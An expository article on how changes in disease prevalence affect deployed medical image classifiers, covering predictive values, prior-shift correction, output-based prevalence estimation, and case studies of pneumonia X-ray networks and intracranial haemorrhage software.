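# Prevalence shift in deployed medical image and diagnostic classifiers

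## What a change in prevalence does to a diagnostic classifier

A diagnostic classifier estimates the probability that a patient has a particular disease from a medical image or a set of measurements. Its developers fit it to data from past patients whose diagnoses they know. The prevalence of the disease, meaning the share of patients who have it, often differs between the development data and the hospital where the classifier is later used. This difference is called prevalence shift. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, list season, geography and the way researchers select their cases among the common causes. Developers can also cause it by balancing the numbers of diseased and healthy patients in the training set, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

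Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a hospital where one patient in five has the disease, about two alarms in three are correct. If the disease becomes rarer, so that fewer than one patient in twenty has it, only about three in ten are. The classifier still flags the same percentage of each group, but there are fewer patients with the disease to produce true alarms and more without it to produce false ones.

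Four standard measures show what changed and what stayed the same. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the classifier flags (80% here), and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag (90%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is what a doctor looking at a flagged X-ray needs to know. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider the predictive values more relevant in the clinic, because sensitivity and specificity start from the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the classifier gives its output.

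All four measures depend on a decision threshold, or cut-off, which is the probability at or above which the output counts as an alarm. Calibration is a property of the probabilities themselves, namely how closely they match observed frequencies. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a well-calibrated classifier for which 80% of the patients who receive a score of 0.8 have the disease.

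### Predictive values

Write p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A true alarm requires a diseased patient whom the classifier flags, and the share of such patients is Se × p. A false alarm requires a healthy patient whom it flags, and their share is (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The PPV is the true alarms divided by all alarms, which is Bayes' rule applied to a positive result:

PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

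The same reasoning for the patients without an alarm gives

NPV = Sp × (1 − p) / [Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p]

The table shows this for an illustrative sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. The two prevalences come from the live deployment of a COVID-19 chest X-ray classifier in 12 Minnesota hospitals. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* describes that deployment.

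| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20.4% | Prevalence 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 163 | 38 |
| Diseased, not flagged | 41 | 10 |
| Healthy, flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 716 | 857 |
| PPV | 67% | 29% |
| NPV | 95% | 99% |

The rise in NPV does not mean the classifier has become better at detecting disease, since it misses one diseased patient in five at either prevalence. At a prevalence of 4.8%, a program that never raised an alarm would have an NPV of 95.2%. The number of alarms is also a poor measure of the change in prevalence. Prevalence fell by a factor of more than four, but alarms fell by less than half, from 243 to about 134 per 1,000 patients.

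The effect of prevalence is easier to see in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. A prevalence of 20.4% means odds of 0.204/0.796, or 0.256. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of disease in the population multiplied by Se/(1 − Sp), which is 8 in this example. Half of alarms are therefore correct when the population odds are 1 to 8, a prevalence of 11.1%, and most are false when prevalence is lower.

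The same arithmetic applies outside machine learning. In a November 2020 letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reminded clinicians that it applies to COVID-19 antigen tests, using the example of a hypothetical test with 98% specificity. At a prevalence of 10%, the test's positive predictive value would be 80%, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2020). At a prevalence of 0.1%, 96% of its positive results would be false, according to MedTech Dive's report on the letter.

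A close parallel from imaging is *AETHER*, a smartphone video system that monitors surgically transplanted tissue for loss of blood supply. In the study, 24% of patients had this complication, and the system's PPV was 0.71 and its NPV 0.94. The study calculated that, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 0.29 and the NPV about 0.99 at a more realistic prevalence of 5%.

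### Correcting the predicted probabilities

The predicted probabilities go wrong along with the alarms. A classifier's probability combines two things: how common the disease was in the development data, and how strongly this patient's image points towards disease. Bayes' rule separates them. The odds of disease given an image equal the odds of disease in the population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more often such an image comes from a diseased patient than from a healthy one. If only the prevalence changes, the likelihood ratio stays put and the population odds are the only part that needs replacing. With p₁ for the old prevalence and p₂ for the new one:

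new odds = old odds × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

This is the prior-shift correction ("prior" because statisticians call the prevalence a prior probability). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula as a theorem about changing base rates. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, treated it as already well known. They motivated it with the case-control study, in which researchers recruit half their subjects with the disease and half without. The outputs of a model trained on such data reflect a prevalence of 50%, whatever the prevalence in the wider population.

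A calibrated classifier might give a patient a 60% probability of disease (odds of 1.5) when prevalence is 20.4%. If prevalence falls to 4.8%, the population odds fall from 0.256 to 0.050, which is equivalent to multiplying them by 0.197. Multiplying the original patient's odds by the same factor gives odds of about 0.295 for a patient in the new population with an identical image. This is a probability of about 23%, so the new patient is more likely not to have the disease.

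The correction needs no retraining or new images, but it does need the new prevalence and calibrated probabilities from the classifier. Godau and colleagues note that neural networks tend not to be calibrated after training. If the classifier had given that 60% when the true probability was 40%, the correct probability after the shift would be about 12%, but the formula would still return 23%. Researchers seem to give recalibration little thought. Godau and colleagues reviewed 53 studies from 2020 to early 2023 that had used the same public datasets as theirs, and only one explicitly mentioned it.

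Without correction, the mean prediction moves toward the new prevalence but does not reach it. Let Δ be the mean predicted probability among diseased patients minus the mean among healthy patients. If a classifier's mean prediction equalled the old prevalence, p₁, its mean at the new prevalence, p₂, is p₁ + Δ × (p₂ − p₁). This lies between p₁ and p₂ because Δ is between 0 and 1. If Δ were 0.4, the mean prediction in the example would fall only to about 14%, against a true prevalence of 4.8%. Calibration-in-the-large, meaning observed prevalence minus mean predicted probability, would then be about −9 percentage points.

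### Why the AUROC does not move

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the measure developers most often quote, cannot show any of these effects. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a classifier that cannot tell them apart and 1 for one that always can. The comparison takes one patient from each group however rare the disease is, so the AUROC is the same at a prevalence of 20.4%, 4.8% or 0.1%, as long as scores within each group keep the same distribution.

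Nor can it tell corrected probabilities from uncorrected ones. The prior-shift correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, which leaves the ranking intact, and the AUROC depends on nothing but ranking. Van Calster and colleagues make the point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. One could divide all its probabilities by 100, so that even a woman at extreme risk appeared safe, and the AUROC would be unchanged. The model's actual results show that the two properties can come apart. In a validation on 894 women already scheduled for surgery, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. (That gap need not be the work of prevalence alone.)

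Resampling test participants to simulate a lower prevalence leaves any classifier's AUROC unchanged, apart from sampling noise. *Sounds of COVID-19* did this with a classifier that works from audio recordings, obtained AUROCs of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.69 at prevalences of 5%, 10% and 20%, and took the stability as a promising sign for real-world screening. However, at a fixed cut-off, going from the balanced test set to a prevalence of 5% divides the odds that an alarm is correct by 19, and AUROC does not reflect this change.

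AUROC is still worth reporting. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it is not misleading when a disease is rare, because it properly measures how well a classifier separates patients with the disease from those without it. They want a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness reported alongside it. In *Between a ROC and a Hard Place*, Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues (2018) recommend something simpler, a plot of the test's expected performance against prevalence, so that a hospital could look up the expected performance at its own prevalence.

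### The label-shift assumption

Both the worked example and the correction rely on the label-shift assumption, which is that only prevalence changes, while diseased patients and healthy patients each look the same as before. With x for the image and y for the diagnosis, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. This is a strong condition because the new diseased patients must, as a group, match the old ones in everything the classifier can detect in an image, and so must the healthy patients.

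A tumour or an infection causes the shadow on a scan, not the reverse. So if the disease becomes rarer for reasons outside the body, such as the end of an epidemic wave, there is no obvious reason why the shadows in patients who still have it should look different, though only data can show whether they do.

Castro and colleagues test the direction of cause by asking whether digitally editing the image would have changed the label. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so for a skin-cancer classifier trained on biopsy labels, the disease causes the image. It would change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" based on the picture, so in that case the image causes the label. For labels from radiology reports, the direction is harder to determine because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. The source of the diagnoses therefore matters when deciding whether to apply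 the correction, and Godau and colleagues include checking it in the first step of their procedure.

Selecting patients for a dataset by diagnosis alone has the same effect as a change in prevalence. But doctors biopsy skin lesions that look suspicious, so whether a lesion enters a dataset of biopsied lesions depends on its appearance as well as on disease, which the correction does not handle.

Three other changes can look similar from a distance:

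- Acquisition shift is a change in how images or measurements are made, such as a new scanner, so that the same anatomy yields a different image whether or not the patient is ill.
- A change in patient mix, towards older people for example, can alter how both groups look, and where it is a pure covariate shift, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as new inputs with an unchanged probability of disease for any given input, the prior-shift correction would introduce an error instead of removing one.
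- A new disease brings in patients who resemble neither group in the development data, as when a hospital tool for predicting blood-culture results ran on 328 COVID-19 cases in a year of live use, although *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* records that its training data contained none.

### Why the old cut-off is no longer the best one

A cut-off is a bargain between two errors, missing a diseased patient and alarming over a healthy one. With C_FN for the cost of a miss and C_FP for the cost of a false alarm, where cost covers any kind of harm, the average cost per patient is

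p × (1 − Se) × C_FN + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × C_FP

The lower the prevalence, the less sensitivity matters relative to specificity. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, one percentage point of sensitivity is worth about 2.3 points of specificity at a prevalence of 20.4%, but less than half a point at 4.8%. A cut-off that struck the right balance at the higher prevalence will produce too many false alarms for the misses it prevents at the lower one, so it should be raised.

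How far the cut-off should rise depends on the costs. Elkan showed that the best threshold on a correct probability depends only on the costs, and if right decisions cost nothing, it is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). If a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 10%. Doctors often use this threshold with ADNEX, where it means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. If the hospital corrects its probabilities, the threshold stays at 10%. If it doesn't, a true probability of 10% corresponds to a score of about 36%, and flagging everyone who scores above 10% will include some patients whose real risk is only about 2%. With equal costs, the threshold on a correct probability is 50%, and the formula in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a cut-off of about 84% on the uncorrected score.

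Some developers avoid specifying how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and instead choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the Youden index cut-off). That cut-off does not move under label shift. Van Calster and colleagues object that it implicitly sets the risk threshold equal to the prevalence. In the worked example, this would mean treating a miss as about four times as bad as a false alarm at 20.4% prevalence and about twenty times as bad at 4.8%, with no medical reason for the change.

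The harm from each kind of error has to be judged on medical grounds, and these judgments vary a good deal. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold for ADNEX between 5% and 40%. For software that detects bleeding inside the skull, the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40 to 50% of alerts would be false among unselected emergency patients. It still rates the burden as manageable because an alert only brings a radiologist to the scan sooner.

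## How prevalence is estimated from a classifier's outputs

Correcting the probabilities requires the current prevalence, which a hospital seldom knows. Staff could estimate it by confirming the diagnoses of a recent sample of patients, but this takes time and often requires further tests. Output-based prevalence estimation instead uses the scores the classifier has already given those patients, so it needs no new diagnoses. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists two methods as the state of the art. The confusion-matrix estimator starts from the share of patients the classifier flags, and the maximum-likelihood estimator starts from the predicted probabilities. Both rely on the label-shift assumption.

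### The confusion-matrix estimator

Some flagged patients have the disease and the rest are false alarms. With q for the share of all patients the classifier flags, and FPR for the false-positive rate (1 − Sp), the two groups add up to

q = Se × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The developers measured Se and FPR on patients with known diagnoses, and the hospital can count q. That leaves one unknown:

p = (q − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

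The classifier from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Suppose it now flags 13.36% of patients. It would flag 10% if nobody had the disease, so the excess is 3.36 percentage points. Each percentage point of prevalence adds 0.7 points to the flagged share, so the estimated prevalence is 3.36/0.7 = 4.8%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment. The version for several classes uses the confusion matrix, a table of the classifier's calls against the true diagnoses. Saerens and colleagues already called it the standard procedure in 2002. Lipton, Wang and Smola presented the machine-learning form, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), in *Detecting and Correcting for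 Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. They added a proof that the estimate converges on the true prevalence as the samples grow, with error bounds that do not depend on how many pixels an image has.

The method only counts alarms, so it does not need calibrated probabilities. A "soft" version replaces the flagged share with the mean predicted probability, and replaces Se and FPR with the mean predicted probabilities among diseased and healthy patients, respectively. In the earlier example, where the mean prediction fell only to about 14%, this version also recovers the 4.8%.

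### Sampling error and impossible estimates

The flagged share varies by chance from one group of patients to the next, and dividing by Se − FPR magnifies the variation. For n patients the standard error is

√[q × (1 − q) / n] / (Se − FPR)

With 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval around 4.8% runs from roughly 1.8% to 7.8%. A department that takes 50 X-rays a day needs 20 days to collect that many. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window lowers the error but makes the estimate less current.

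The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as exact, although developers estimate them from a limited validation set. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the fuller version, in which m diseased and r healthy validation patients supplied the two rates:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se − FPR)²

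If the validation set had 1,000 patients at the old prevalence of 20.4%, the standard error in the example would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 points. Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because at a low prevalence nearly every patient is healthy. More unlabelled scans cannot remove this uncertainty, so even with a million new patients the standard error would stay near 1.5 points.

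Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive (5.3%). The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which an earlier validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the classifier flags 9% of patients, the estimate is (0.09 − 0.10)/0.70, or −1.4%, and if it flags more than 80%, the estimate exceeds 100%. This can happen by chance or because the sensitivity or specificity has changed. In a sample of 100 patients with a true prevalence of 4.8%, the classifier will by chance flag fewer than ten about one time in eight, making the estimate negative. Among 1,000 patients, chance could easily explain a flagged share of 9% if none had the disease, but 7% would be strong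 evidence that the specificity had risen above 0.90.

BBSE usually sets negative values to zero. This is sensible for later calculations, but a hospital that sees only the zero misses a warning about the classifier's error rates.

Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, objects that the standard method yields a brittle single number and ignores sampling noise. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show the effect of ignoring that noise in a simulation with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples. They treated the estimate as exact and used it to build prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but the sets contained it well under 90% of the time. They propose putting a confidence interval around each measured rate and keeping every prevalence compatible with all of the intervals.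 In the example, the 796 healthy validation patients give an interval of about 8% to 12% for the false-positive rate. Even if the flagged share and the sensitivity were known exactly, any prevalence from 2.0% to 7.4% would fit.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. If the hospital knew the new prevalence, it could correct every patient's probability, and the mean of the corrected probabilities would equal that prevalence. It knows neither, so the method starts with a guess and improves it:

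1. Take the old prevalence, p₁, as the first guess, g.
2. Apply the prior-shift correction to every new patient's probability, from p₁ to g.
3. Make the mean of the corrected probabilities the new g.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until g stops changing.

A simplified version of the example classifier, calibrated at a prevalence of 20.4%, outputs 67% for flagged patients and 5.4% for everyone else. In the new population it flags 13.36% of patients, so the mean output is 13.6%, which becomes the second guess at the prevalence. The next guesses are 10.4%, 8.6% and 7.5%, and the procedure settles at 4.8% after about twenty rounds.

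This matches the confusion-matrix estimate because a two-valued score carries no more information than a flag. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) generalise this point in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, treating the confusion matrix as a coarse way of calibrating a classifier. They found maximum likelihood more accurate in their experiments and attribute this to the finer detail it keeps in the scores.

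The iteration is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical algorithm, and it moves towards the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local peak. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, later proved that the likelihood is concave, so it has no local peak lower than the global one. The estimate also always stays between 0 and 100%. When the two-valued classifier flags 9% of patients, successive estimates shrink towards zero.

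The procedure requires calibrated probabilities. Step 2 uses each probability to calculate how much the classifier's output changes the odds of disease. At a prevalence of 20.4%, an output of 67% means that an alarm multiplies those odds by 8. If the classifier were overconfident and gave the same flagged patients 80%, the procedure would treat each alarm as multiplying the odds by almost 16 and would estimate prevalence at 11.2% instead of 4.8%. The confusion-matrix estimator would still return 4.8%, because the same patients would be flagged. For one simple two-class classifier, Garg and colleagues derived a formula in which the error grows with both the size of the shift and the miscalibration.

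Developers can recalibrate the classifier before estimating prevalence, using labelled patients they kept out of training. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a popular technique that divides the network's raw scores by a single constant, often left the probabilities too high or too low on average. They recommend adding a correction for that bias. For a two-class test, the result is Platt scaling, which passes the raw score through a logistic curve with a fitted slope and intercept.

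They also recommend setting p₁ to the mean calibrated output on the old patients instead of the share who had the disease. If nothing had changed and the overconfident classifier still flagged 24.3% of patients, setting p₁ to the true 20.4% would give an estimate of 26%, wrongly indicating a rise. Setting it to the classifier's mean output on the old patients, 23.5%, would give an estimate of 23.5%, correctly indicating no change.

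The tolerable amount of miscalibration depends on its form. Saerens and colleagues obtained reasonable estimates from imperfect probabilities. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports an exploratory simulation in which EM estimates got worse as the probabilities became more distorted but stayed far better than no correction. Garg and colleagues, however, report that maximum likelihood does worse than BBSE with an ordinary neural network that has not been recalibrated.

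### One flagged share, two possible causes

Suppose prevalence stays at 4.8%, but the hospital buys a new scanner whose images lead the classifier to flag 13% of healthy patients instead of 10%, which lowers specificity from 0.90 to 0.87. The flagged share rises from 13.4% to 16.2%, and the confusion-matrix formula, which still uses the old specificity, gives a prevalence of 8.9%. Only 24% of alarms are now correct, but the hospital would conclude that 44% are and that prevalence had nearly doubled.

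A real rise in prevalence to 8.9% with the old scanner would also produce a flagged share of 16.2%. With two classes and a single threshold, the outputs give only one number, q, but prevalence, sensitivity and specificity could all have changed, and infinitely many combinations of the three give the same q. The standard error does not reveal this problem because it measures only sampling error, so collecting more patients narrows the interval around the wrong value.

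Output-based prevalence estimates for a rare disease depend mostly on whether the distribution of the classifier's outputs for healthy patients stays the same. In the example, each percentage point of lost specificity adds about 1.4 percentage points to the estimated prevalence. A fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would lower the estimate only from 4.8% to 4.1%, because so few patients have the disease.

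Changes in prevalence and specificity can also cancel out. If prevalence fell from 20.4% to 4.8% while specificity dropped to about 0.785, the flagged share would remain at 24.3% and the estimated prevalence at 20.4%.

Lipton and colleagues introduce BBSE with the example of a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then 5% in January. They suspect the true prevalence is even higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate it. This reasoning is sound if the label-shift assumption holds, but new X-ray equipment installed over the holidays could also raise the rate to 5%.

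### What the full distribution of scores adds

A classifier's scores give more information than the number of patients above one cut-off. Suppose developers also recorded that 50% of diseased patients and 2% of healthy patients score above a stricter cut-off. In the scanner example, assume that all the extra false alarms have scores between the two cut-offs.

| Share of patients above | Usual cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
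|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients, in development | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy patients, in development | 10% | 2% |
| All patients, prevalence rises to 8.9% | 16.2% | 6.3% |
| All patients, new scanner and prevalence 4.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% |

If prevalence has really risen, both cut-offs give an estimate of 8.9%. After the change of scanner, the usual cut-off still gives 8.9%, but the stricter one gives 4.8%. No single prevalence fits both estimates, so either the label-shift assumption has failed or the gap is due to chance. With 1,000 patients, the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates, so it is detectable, but not by a wide margin. The gap alone is not enough to determine which estimate to trust.

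Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general check, which is to reweight the old labelled patients to the estimated prevalence and compare them with the new patients on a set of image features. If only prevalence has changed, the two groups should match to within sampling error.

Neither check can catch every violation. Suppose the new scanner makes about 4.3% of healthy patients score exactly as diseased patients do, perhaps because an artefact resembles the disease. The share of healthy patients above the usual cut-off is again 13%, but 4.1% now exceed the stricter one, and both cut-offs give a prevalence estimate of 8.9%. Dividing the scores more finely would not help, because a real outbreak would produce the same mixture of scores.

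Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that when a small share of the new data fits none of the known classes, the added error of the maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on the size of that share. But even a small error can be large relative to the prevalence of a rare disease. In the scanner example, the altered patients are about 4% of the total and shift the estimate by about 4 percentage points, nearly as much as the true prevalence.

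When the assumption holds, finer scores improve precision. Using both cut-offs lowers the standard error in the example from 1.5 to 1.2 points, about as much as adding 50% more patients would. Garg and colleagues also found in a simulation that the error fell as they divided the scores into more bins. However, they had access to the true probabilities, and they caution that with a fixed amount of labelled data, too many bins can make the calibration worse.

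*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) describes a method for two-class problems that uses binned scores. The method estimates the prevalence together with the distributions of scores among diseased and healthy patients, so its intervals include uncertainty from both the validation data and the new patients. Its assumption is slightly weaker than label shift, because the images may change as long as the scores within each group keep the same distribution.

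### Alarm, estimate and correction

Papers on label shift often discuss three tasks together: detecting a change, estimating the new prevalence, and adjusting the classifier. Each task needs different evidence, and success at one does not imply success at the next.

Detecting a shift in a classifier's outputs takes less data than estimating the new prevalence. Black-box shift detection (BBSD), as Lipton and colleagues call it, compares recent outputs with those from the development period using a standard two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 patients from each period, the fall in the share of patients flagged from 24.3% to 13.4% is more than six times its standard error, so the test would almost certainly raise an alarm. The prevalence estimate from the same patients would still range from about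 2% to 8%. Under the label-shift assumption, an alarm means that prevalence has changed. Without that assumption, it can instead result from a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a software fault, and the absence of an alarm can mean that two changes have cancelled out.

Estimating the size of a prevalence change from a classifier's outputs assumes that prevalence is what changed those outputs. Any error in the estimate carries over into the corrected probabilities for individual patients. For the earlier patient, correcting to a prevalence of 4.8% lowered the probability from 60% to 23%. The ends of the sampling interval, 1.8% and 7.8%, give corrected probabilities of 10% and 33%. The mistaken estimate of 8.9% from the scanner example gives 36%.

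Even when the prevalence estimate is right, the prior-shift correction can fail if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated. BBSE can recover a prevalence of 4.8% from such scores, but the correction needs calibrated ones. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier with weighted examples. Here, each diseased patient would have a weight of 0.24 and each healthy patient a weight of 1.20. Alexandari and colleagues note that this weighting works less well than expected in deep networks. A hospital that moves the cut-off instead of adjusting the scores still needs the prevalence estimate.

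Correcting for a change in prevalence that hasn't happened can slightly reduce accuracy. In a test on artificial data with unchanged prevalence, Saerens and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 87.0% to 86.9% after their adjustment. They therefore advise correcting only when a likelihood-ratio test shows that the new prevalence explains the scores significantly better than the old one. Lipton and colleagues likewise propose waiting until a test detects a shift. This rule prevents corrections based on random fluctuation, but not the error in the scanner example, because with enough patients a new scanner also triggers the test.

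## Differences in prevalence between hospitals and datasets

A hospital that installs a classifier developed elsewhere usually differs from the development site in more than prevalence. Its scanners, patients and criteria for whom to scan can also differ, and any of these differences can alter sensitivity and specificity. A low PPV at the new site can therefore have several causes. Bayes' rule gives the PPV expected at the new prevalence if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. If the observed PPV differs from this value by more than chance would explain, sensitivity, specificity or both have changed too.

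### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of how well chest X-ray classifiers perform at a new hospital. They collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on held-out images. The experiment was retrospective, and no hospital used the networks on patients.

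The table gives the AUROCs, with the prevalence of pneumonia in each source.

| Training images | NIH (1.2%) | Mount Sinai (34.2%) | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana (1.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-source network performed worse at the other network's hospital than at its own. Neither performed significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

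The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images but did much worse on each source separately. The pooled figure is higher because AUROC compares pairs of diseased and healthy patients, and in about 73% of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get all of those pairs right without looking for signs of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that this ranking alone has an AUROC of 0.861.

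A network trained to identify the source hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into inpatient and emergency ones with no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% among the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% among the emergency ones. Even a classifier trained and used at a single hospital could therefore learn to treat the type of machine as a sign of disease.

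To test whether the prevalence gap made the hospital a useful clue, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% and varied only how the positive cases were split between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the two hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
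| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal prevalences, knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled images. As the prevalence gap widened, the pooled AUROC rose far more than chance could explain. The drop in AUROC in Indiana is less certain, because the 95% interval for the most unequal set (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819). The experiment is better evidence that a prevalence gap inflates internal test results than that it lowers performance at other hospitals.

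Prevalence had a much larger effect on PPV. At a cut-off chosen for 95% sensitivity, the Mount Sinai network had a PPV of 48.2% at its own hospital and 1.4% on NIH images. The lower prevalence alone would have reduced it to about 2.0%. The further drop to 1.4% raises the number of false alarms for every true one from 49 to about 70. This comparison makes the network look better than it would in real use, because Zech and colleagues reset the cut-off at each site.

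Differences in how pneumonia was defined also explained part of the gap in prevalence. At Mount Sinai, the software that extracted diagnoses from radiology reports counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Most of the images there came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's all came from outpatients. The labels "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" therefore covered different kinds of patient at different sites, so the label-shift assumption did not hold.

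### Brain haemorrhage software in routine use

Later studies have examined commercial products in use at hospitals, where radiologists have to check each false alarm. The clearest comparisons are of software that flags intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on head CT scans, because researchers have tested the same versions at very different prevalences.

*Automated Cerebral Hemorrhage Detection Using RAPID* (Heit, Coelho and colleagues, 2021) evaluated RAPID ICH on 308 scans, of which 51.3% showed a haemorrhage, and found a positive predictive value (PPV) of 95.6%. Several of the researchers were paid consultants to the manufacturer. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) later checked the same version's results for 844 consecutive scans from a Danish emergency department in 2021. Only 7.5% of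 these scans showed a haemorrhage. The software had flagged 55 scans correctly and 203 wrongly, a PPV of 21.3%.

In the test by Heit and colleagues, an alert multiplied the odds of haemorrhage by 20.5. The Danish odds before an alert were 63 to 781, or 0.081. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.65, or a PPV of 62%. The lower prevalence therefore explains a fall in PPV from 96% to 62%, but not the further fall to 21%. Specificity had also dropped from 95.3% to 74.0%, and sensitivity from 95.6% to 87.3%, so a Danish alert multiplied the odds by only 3.4.

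Chance in the small baseline test does not account for the gap. Heit and colleagues saw only seven false alarms, so the 95% interval for the multiplier is wide, from 9.9 to 42. That interval gives an expected Danish PPV of 44% to 77%, and the observed PPV is well below 44%.

The odds that an alert was correct fell by a factor of about 80, of which prevalence accounts for a factor of 13 and the poorer error rates for a factor of 6. In percentage points, the split depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the fall in prevalence first attributes 33 points to prevalence and 41 to the poorer error rates. If the Danish error rates are applied first, at the old prevalence, they account for only 18 points, and the fall in prevalence accounts for the other 57.

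Neuroradiologists traced 35% of the false alarms to thickening of the brain's outer membrane and 29% to calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the fluid around the brain. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median patient age was 67. Antulov and colleagues suggest that the small share of positive scans could also explain the lower sensitivity and specificity. Under the label-shift assumption, however, prevalence does not affect either measure, and the calcium deposits suggest instead that the scans without haemorrhage differed in appearance. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans achieved a PPV of 45.5%, so the rarity of haemorrhage did not make a PPV of 21% unavoidable.

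The same version of RAPID ICH did somewhat better in a study by Eldaya and colleagues at another hospital. According to the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, 37 of 307 scans there showed a haemorrhage and the PPV was 44.7%.

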